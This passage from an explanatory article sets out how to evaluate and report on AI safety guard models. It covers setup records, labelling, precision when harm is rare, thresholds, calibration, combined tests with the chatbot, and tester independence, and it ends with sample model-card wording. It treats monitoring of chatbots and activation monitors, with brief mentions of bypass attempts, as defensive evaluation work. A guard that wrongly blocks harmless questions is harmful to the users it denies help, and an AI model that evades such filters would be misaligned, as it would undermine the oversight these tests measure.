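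A new policy changes which verdicts are correct, so agreement with the upstream guard can be a bad sign. If the company deletes a category and the filter's verdicts stay exactly the same, the guard may be ignoring the edit, as DynaGuard often did in the tests described earlier. The company needs a full evaluation, with items labelled under its own policy. It can still use a paired test to check that the edit didn't affect the categories it left alone.

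Fine-tuned guards also need a full evaluation. YouthSafe's recall on risky conversations was 23 points higher than that of the guard it came from, so the two must have disagreed on at least 23% of those conversations. With that much disagreement, the original guard's results are almost useless for estimating how well the new one works. A paired test on older categories, such as weapons, would show whether training on youth risks had made the guard worse at them, but it couldn't measure recall on the new categories. A model converted to a new task, such as the guard Meta made from Llama 4 Scout, also needs a full evaluation because the upstream model has no comparable result to inherit.

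Many derivatives combine several changes, and the effects can add up. If an 8-bit copy disagrees with the original on 1% of messages, and a wrapper around that copy changes 2% of its verdicts on the same messages, the finished filter disagrees with the original on at most 3%. Similarly, three developers who each accept a two-point loss of recall could together lose six points without anyone failing a test. The EU's Code seems to guard against this drift by requiring a new reference model to have completed the full assessment process, which excludes a model whose developer skipped part of it because the model was "similarly safe". A developer at the end of such a chain should compare the finished filter with the guard that the upstream developer tested.

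## What an independent evaluation of a guard model should report

If the homework company fine-tunes its guard or changes the policy, it needs a full evaluation, and the school may prefer one from an outside tester. Most of what the tester should report helps readers avoid applying the results to the wrong guard, messages or kind of error.

### The system under test

The tester should record every part of the tested system that can change a verdict, because the name "Llama Guard 4" alone could refer to Meta's own setup, a 4-bit copy or the homework filter.

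| What to record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, by repository and revision | Crediting one version of a guard with another's results |
| Precision and quantization method | Assuming that a compressed copy gives the original's verdicts |
| Full template | Applying a result for single prompts to long conversations |
| Full policy text | Comparing guards that had different tasks |
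| Parser, with its rule for unreadable outputs | Treating a missing verdict as "safe" without noticing |
| Threshold and how the tester chose it | Mistaking a stricter setting for a better guard |
| Generation settings | Expecting a fast setting to match a slow one |
| Serving software and its version | Blaming the weights for a loading fault |

Generation settings matter most for guards that reason before they answer. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared a new guard from the company Reflection with seven open models. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b then caught 66.1% of harmful requests at its high reasoning setting and 40.6% at its low one. Because the researchers kept track of the serving software, readers can see that the two runs used different builds and that reasoning may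 not explain the whole gap.

An evaluation should report a date as well as a name for the version tested. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a model from TypeSafe AI under the name "jev-latest". Such a name usually refers to the current version, so someone who repeats the test next year may be testing a different model. Some guards change quickly. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that finds new threats in live traffic and retrains the security company Sangfor's guard to catch them. The guard went through six updates, and adapting it to a new threat took 16 to 24 hours.

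A few guards can also search the web, for example to check whether a charity mentioned in a reply exists. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Mozilla.ai, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per check and GPT-5 Nano only 0.2. For such a guard, the tester should report the underlying model and how often the guard used its tools.

### The test data

The tester should give each dataset's source and revision, since Mozilla.ai's registry treats two revisions of ToxicChat as incomparable. Readers also need to know who labelled the items and under which rules. In Reflection's own test set, three language models decided by majority vote whether each reply was harmful. A different jury of models labelled the guard's training data, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 83% of replies. If the test labels are about as reliable, a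 difference of a point or two between guards may be due more to labelling errors than to the guards themselves.

Testers sometimes remove items whose labels conflict with the guard's policy, as Ovalle and colleagues did with ten public test sets. They had two general models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judge every item under Reflection's policy, and dropped an item when both models disagreed with its label. This removed about 16% of the items, nearly nine in ten of which were labeled harmful. On the full sets of requests, Mistral's guard Shieldstral had a slightly higher average F1 than Reflection's guard, 0.819 against 0.816. On the filtered sets, Reflection's guard scored 0.941 and Shieldstral scored 0.874.

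Filtering is defensible, because a guard shouldn't lose points for following its policy. But here it changed which guard ranked first, and the two models that did the filtering were also in the comparison. Ovalle and colleagues published scores with and without the filtering, as any tester who drops items should.

An evaluation should separately report results on benchmarks that overlap with the guard model's training data. Hu does this for WildGuard and Aegis-Guard, which trained on data overlapping the benchmarks of the same names. Results on newly written prompts should also be separate, given how far Qwen3Guard's recall fell on them in Young's test. Ming and colleagues have published nine test sets for six recent threats, including harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese and requests for help with gambling. Developers can now train on those sets too, so testers should say when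 their new prompts were written and perhaps keep some private.

### Error rates when harm is rare

As the earlier example of 1,000 prompts showed, precision and F1 depend on how much of the traffic is harmful. If π is the harmful share,

precision = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

If 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, a guard with Meta's recall of 69% and false positive rate of 11% would flag 69 of the 100 harmful messages and 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 69 of the 1,158 flagged messages would be harmful, a precision of 6%.

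| Harmful share of traffic | Precision | F1 | Harmless messages flagged for each harmful one caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 86% | 0.77 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 6% | 0.11 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.01 | 159 |

The guard is the same in every row, but its F1 changes with the share of messages that are harmful, so a report that gives F1 should also give that share. If 1% of messages are harmful and recall stays the same, the false positive rate would have to fall from 11% to about 0.7% for half of the flagged messages to be harmful.

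Recall and the false positive rate don't change with the share of harmful messages, as long as the kinds of harmful and harmless messages stay the same. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for a local language context, reports the false positive rate because false positives had annoyed users and raised maintenance costs in the researchers' own deployments. HiveTrace, which runs a public leaderboard of guards, combines the two rates by taking the harmonic mean of recall and the share of harmless items passed. Meta's rates would give 0.78 at any harmful share. This score ranks guards more steadily than F1, but a school couldn't tell from 0.78 that the filter would block 16 harmless messages for each harmful one it caught.

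To choose between guards, a customer also has to decide how bad each error is. Hu uses this formula for the average cost per message:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is how many times worse it is to miss a harmful message than to flag a harmless one. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 4.8% and missed 34.5% of harmful items. WildGuard had a false positive rate of 13.1% and missed 10.9%, though part of that test overlapped with its training data. At these rates, if 1% of traffic is harmful, WildGuard is the better choice only if λ is at least 35. If 10% is harmful, λ only has to be a little over three. A school worried about self-harm might well accept a λ of 35, while a shop with a customer service chatbot probably wouldn't.

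### Thresholds, categories and intervals

Two guards with nearly the same F1 can catch very different shares of harmful requests once a customer limits false positives. On Reflection's test set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 88.5% for requests and Reflection's guard had 88.8%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and Reflection's guard caught 78.6%. Ovalle and colleagues explain that reasoning models give scores close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold enough to meet the limit loses many correct verdicts.

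The gap between DeepSeek and Reflection's guard at a limit of 5% almost disappears at 10%, where DeepSeek caught 87.3% and Reflection's guard caught 88.6%. The 5% result in the paper's abstract would mislead a customer who can tolerate 10%. The tester should report results at several limits, or the whole curve.

The tester should also choose the threshold using different items from those used for the final result. Cognetti and Krishnamachari picked a threshold that blocked or refused at most 10% of harmless prompts in one part of their data, but the same threshold blocked or refused 14% in the other part. They had only 250 harmless prompts in total. Ovalle and colleagues had 1,716 safe requests and 3,298 safe replies, and when they repeated their comparison with separate items, no model's recall changed by more than 1.2 points.

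Recall for each category can be far from the total. At the 5% limit, Reflection's guard caught 88% of requests related to grooming but only 61% of those about chemical weapons. The second figure comes from 157 requests, so its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 68%. Even a perfect score has a range. The guard caught all 75 harmful replies about fraud, and the interval for that result starts at about 95%. (These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual formula for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.)

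Many testers leave out uncertainty intervals. HiveTrace acknowledges that its leaderboard has neither intervals nor sample sizes, so small differences in rank may mean nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

An evaluation should also report results separately for each language. Dhar and colleagues recommend listing the languages tested, because a claim of multilingual support doesn't identify them. For its work on asylum questions, Mozilla.ai had native speakers score chatbot replies in languages including Farsi, Arabic and Pashto.

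An evaluation should report the number of unreadable outputs separately for harmful and harmless items. Ovalle and colleagues count each unreadable output as an error, either a miss if the item was harmful or a false alarm if it was harmless. This stops a model from gaining by failing to answer. A real filter, however, either passes or blocks every item that gets an unreadable output, so readers need the separate counts to recalculate the miss and false alarm rates for their own filter.

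### Harmless text that looks harmful

An overall false positive rate may be measured mostly on easy messages, so the tester should add harmless messages that look harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* includes a test on PHTest, a set of such prompts, with questions like how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 4 allowed 93% of them, WildGuard 77% and Granite Guardian 2B 28%. WildGuard had the second-highest average F1 of the 13 guards on the paper's other tests, so a customer who looked only at F1 wouldn't have seen that it wrongly flagged 23% of these prompts.

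An output filter also has to handle safe replies to harmful requests. *Safety Reconstructed* attached each of 250 safe replies to a harmless prompt and then to a harmful one. The verdict should have stayed the same because the reply did. With the harmful prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 13 percentage points for Llama Guard 4 and by 42 for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma's verdicts didn't change. A test set that pairs safe replies only with harmless prompts will probably understate the false positive rate of a filter that also sees the chatbot's refusals.

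### Calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters when a company blocks high-scoring messages automatically and sends doubtful ones to a person, because an overconfident guard's mistakes may never reach that person.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

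ECE = Σ (number in group ÷ total number) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts. In 600 of them its average confidence is 95%, but only 85% are correct. In the other 400 its average confidence is 70%, and 65% are correct. The calibration error is the weighted average of the two gaps, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that nine guards tended to be overconfident, and they asked developers to test calibration when releasing new ones. The problem persists in newer guards. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4's calibration error averaged 12.7 points over seven datasets, up from 9.5 for Llama Guard 3, and ranged from 3.4 points on one set of replies to 27.1 on another. In *UniGuard*'s tests, every public guard had an error above 30 points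 on at least one format or policy it hadn't been trained for.

ECE also doesn't distinguish well between many small errors of confidence and a few extreme ones. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood was 1.69 and NemoGuard's was 0.50 (lower is better). Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(*p*) over all items, where *p* is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. A mistake made with 60% confidence scores 0.9, and one made with 99% confidence scores 4.6. Llama Guard 4 therefore seems to make more of its mistakes with near-certainty, and a person who reviewed only its doubtful verdicts wouldn't catch those.

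Good calibration doesn't make a guard accurate. Among the five general models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of harmful content. Calibration error also needs separate figures for harmful and harmless items. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B's error was 3 points on harmful items but 73 on harmless ones, most of which it confidently flagged.

Calibration error is often easy to reduce. Hu converted each general model's probabilities to log-odds and divided them by a single number, fitted on half of the items. This method, called temperature scaling, cut the calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but a developer who uses another threshold has to adjust that threshold to match the rescaled probabilities.

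### Testing the guard with its chatbot

The number of harmful answers that reach users depends on the chatbot as well as the guard. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers ten. If a guard with 69% recall caught both groups equally well, it would stop about seven of those ten. But the guard might mainly recognize blatant requests, which the chatbot already refuses. It could then catch 67 of the 90 and only two of the ten. Its recall would still be 69%, but users would get eight harmful answers instead of about three.

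Cognetti and Krishnamachari measured the combined effect of Jev and a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compared the model alone, the model behind an input filter, and a tiered version. The tiered version blocked the highest-scoring prompts and passed the lowest-scoring ones. For the rest, the model answered and Jev checked the reply.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused or blocked |
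|---|---:|---:|
| Chat model alone | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| With input filter | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiered version | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The researchers counted the guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. With the input filter, Jev blocked 24 of the 27 lost harmless prompts and the model refused the other three, so a developer who wanted to reduce these losses would know to start with the guard.

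The fall from 73% to 2% is impressive, but it depends on the chatbot being guarded. Without the guard, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered most harmful prompts. If a chatbot already refuses nearly all of them, the same guard could prevent far fewer harmful answers and still block about as many harmless questions.

An answer to a harmful prompt can still be safe. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and judged six of them safe. Of the 13 replies that Jev blocked in the tiered version, six were safe. A tester should have people read a sample of the answers, because an automatic search for refusal phrases can't show whether an answer is harmful.

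*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) holds monitors that read a chat model's internal activations to a demanding baseline, the model's own refusals. The researchers set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compare how many harmful prompts the monitor and the model each catch. The monitors did no better than the model. When the researchers instead set the threshold on plain harmless prompts and then used reworded ones, one monitor flagged 72% to 79% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered. The choice of harmless prompts can therefore decide whether a monitor seems worth adding. The same comparison would be useful for separate guard models.

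The combined test should also measure delay. *SoK* (2025), a review of filters against attacks on chatbots, defines it as the average response time with the guard minus the average without it. Artificial Analysis timed guards on their own, one request at a time, on high-end hardware. That is a fair way to compare models, but a school would want to know the delay when a whole class logs on at once. The tester should also say whether the guard holds back the reply until it has checked all of it, since users notice the wait even when the check itself is fast.

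### Who ran the test

A company that tests its own product produces first-party evidence, even if another company made the model inside. If the homework company tests its filter, the test is first-party even though Meta owns Llama Guard 4. Red Hat AI's comparison of Meta's original guard with the 8-bit copy is a mixed case, because Red Hat AI made only the copy and has an interest in the difference being small. First-party evidence can still be good, especially if others can repeat the test.

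Third parties can have interests too. Reflection was an outsider when it tested OpenAI's and Mistral's guards, but the paper introduces a competing product. Artificial Analysis had NVIDIA as its partner. Readers can judge such ties better if the report answers three questions:

- **Who paid?** A tester that hopes for more work from a developer may avoid harsh conclusions.
- **Who chose the data?** A developer can pick datasets on which its guard already does well, even if somebody else runs the test.
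- **Who could veto publication?** If a developer can suppress bad results, the published ones will look too good even when every number is correct.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that people with financial conflicts disclose them and step aside. It also recommends accepting "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't secure a pass by withholding information. That would be the right finding on contamination if a guard model's developer won't describe the model's training data.

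*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access. Downloadable weights largely remove this problem for guards such as Llama Guard 4. The problem remains for hosted guards and for finished products like the homework filter, so reports on these should state what access the tester had and on what terms.

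Developers also need a way to answer. Dhar and colleagues propose that each report link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team that will respond. If a challenge is right, the developer should correct the report or test again.

### A minimum for a small team

The homework company can't do all of this, but a few days' work would give it a useful result. First, it should save the set-up in one file, including the revision of the weights, the template, the policy, the parser, the threshold and the software version. Then it needs three sets of messages:

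- **200 harmful messages** that break its own policy, some of them newly written. If only 1% of student messages are harmful, someone would have to read about 20,000 to find this many, so the company will have to write most of them or take them from public datasets and relabel them.
- **300 ordinary harmless messages**, drawn at random from real traffic if students and the school have agreed to that.
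- **50 harmless questions that look harmful**, such as the one about why nitroglycerin is unstable.

Two people should label every message without seeing each other's labels or the filter's verdicts, and then settle their disagreements. At 30 seconds a message, the labeling would take each person less than five hours. The company should run the complete filter and publish the counts for each set, along with the number of unreadable outputs.

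If a guard caught 69% of 200 harmful messages, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 62% to 75%. If it wrongly flagged 11% of 300 harmless messages, the interval for its false positive rate would run from about 8% to 15%. These intervals are wide, but narrow enough to detect a filter that misses most harmful messages or blocks a third of the harmless ones. Hu found that about 100 items from each of seven benchmarks were enough to rank five models reliably. This is encouraging for a company choosing between guards, although the models differed a lot and a ranking needs less data than a precise rate.

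The sample is too small for most categories. If it had 50 messages about self-harm and the filter caught them all, the filter's true recall for self-harm could still be as low as 93%. The company should add messages for whichever category worries the school most.

### Wording for three model cards

Suppose a company called Larkfield has a filter that runs Llama Guard 4. The wordings below use the company's name instead of "we" in case someone else copies the card. Larkfield's own test results are invented.

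If Larkfield has tested the filter, its card could read:

> Larkfield tested version 1.2 of this filter in December 2026. The filter runs Meta's Llama Guard 4 at 16 bits with Larkfield's own template and policy. The linked file gives the full set-up. The filter caught 131 of 200 harmful English messages (65.5%, 95% interval 59–72%). It blocked 27 of 300 ordinary harmless messages (9%, interval 6–13%) and 9 of 50 harmless questions that look harmful. These counts include four unreadable outputs, which the filter blocks. Two Larkfield employees labelled the messages. No outside party has tested the filter, and Larkfield has not tested it in other languages.

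A reader can see from this what the evidence covers and that it is first-party. The school could also ask for the messages and repeat the test.

If Larkfield hasn't tested the filter, it can still give Meta's results, with their source:

> Larkfield has not tested this filter, which runs Meta's Llama Guard 4 (12B), with unchanged weights, inside a wrapper that Larkfield wrote. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on its own English test set and reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%. Meta's tests did not include Larkfield's wrapper, including its template, its category list and the way it reads the guard's answer, so this filter may miss more harmful messages or block more harmless ones than Meta's figures suggest.

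The warning should appear next to the numbers, where someone shortening the card is less likely to leave it out. The card also shouldn't describe the filter as "69% effective".

If Larkfield has run a paired test, it can explain how its filter compares with Meta's set-up:

> Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% for Llama Guard 4 on its own English test set. Larkfield does not have that test set. In December 2026, Larkfield ran Meta's set-up and version 1.2 of this filter on the same English student messages. Of 2,000 harmful messages, Meta's set-up caught 1,380 and this filter caught 1,364, a loss of 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.0–1.6). Of 3,000 harmless messages, Meta's set-up flagged 330 and this filter flagged 342, an increase of 0.4 points (interval −0.1 to 0.9). Before the test, Larkfield had decided to accept a loss in recall of up to two points and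 an increase in the false positive rate of up to one point. The comparison does not cover other languages or deliberate attempts to bypass the filter.

This wording gives readers a reason to consider Meta's evaluation without claiming that Larkfield repeated it. It also lets them disagree with Larkfield's margins.

The first and third wordings apply only to version 1.2. If Larkfield changes the template in January, the card for the new version should list that version as not yet tested and attribute the December results to the previous version.
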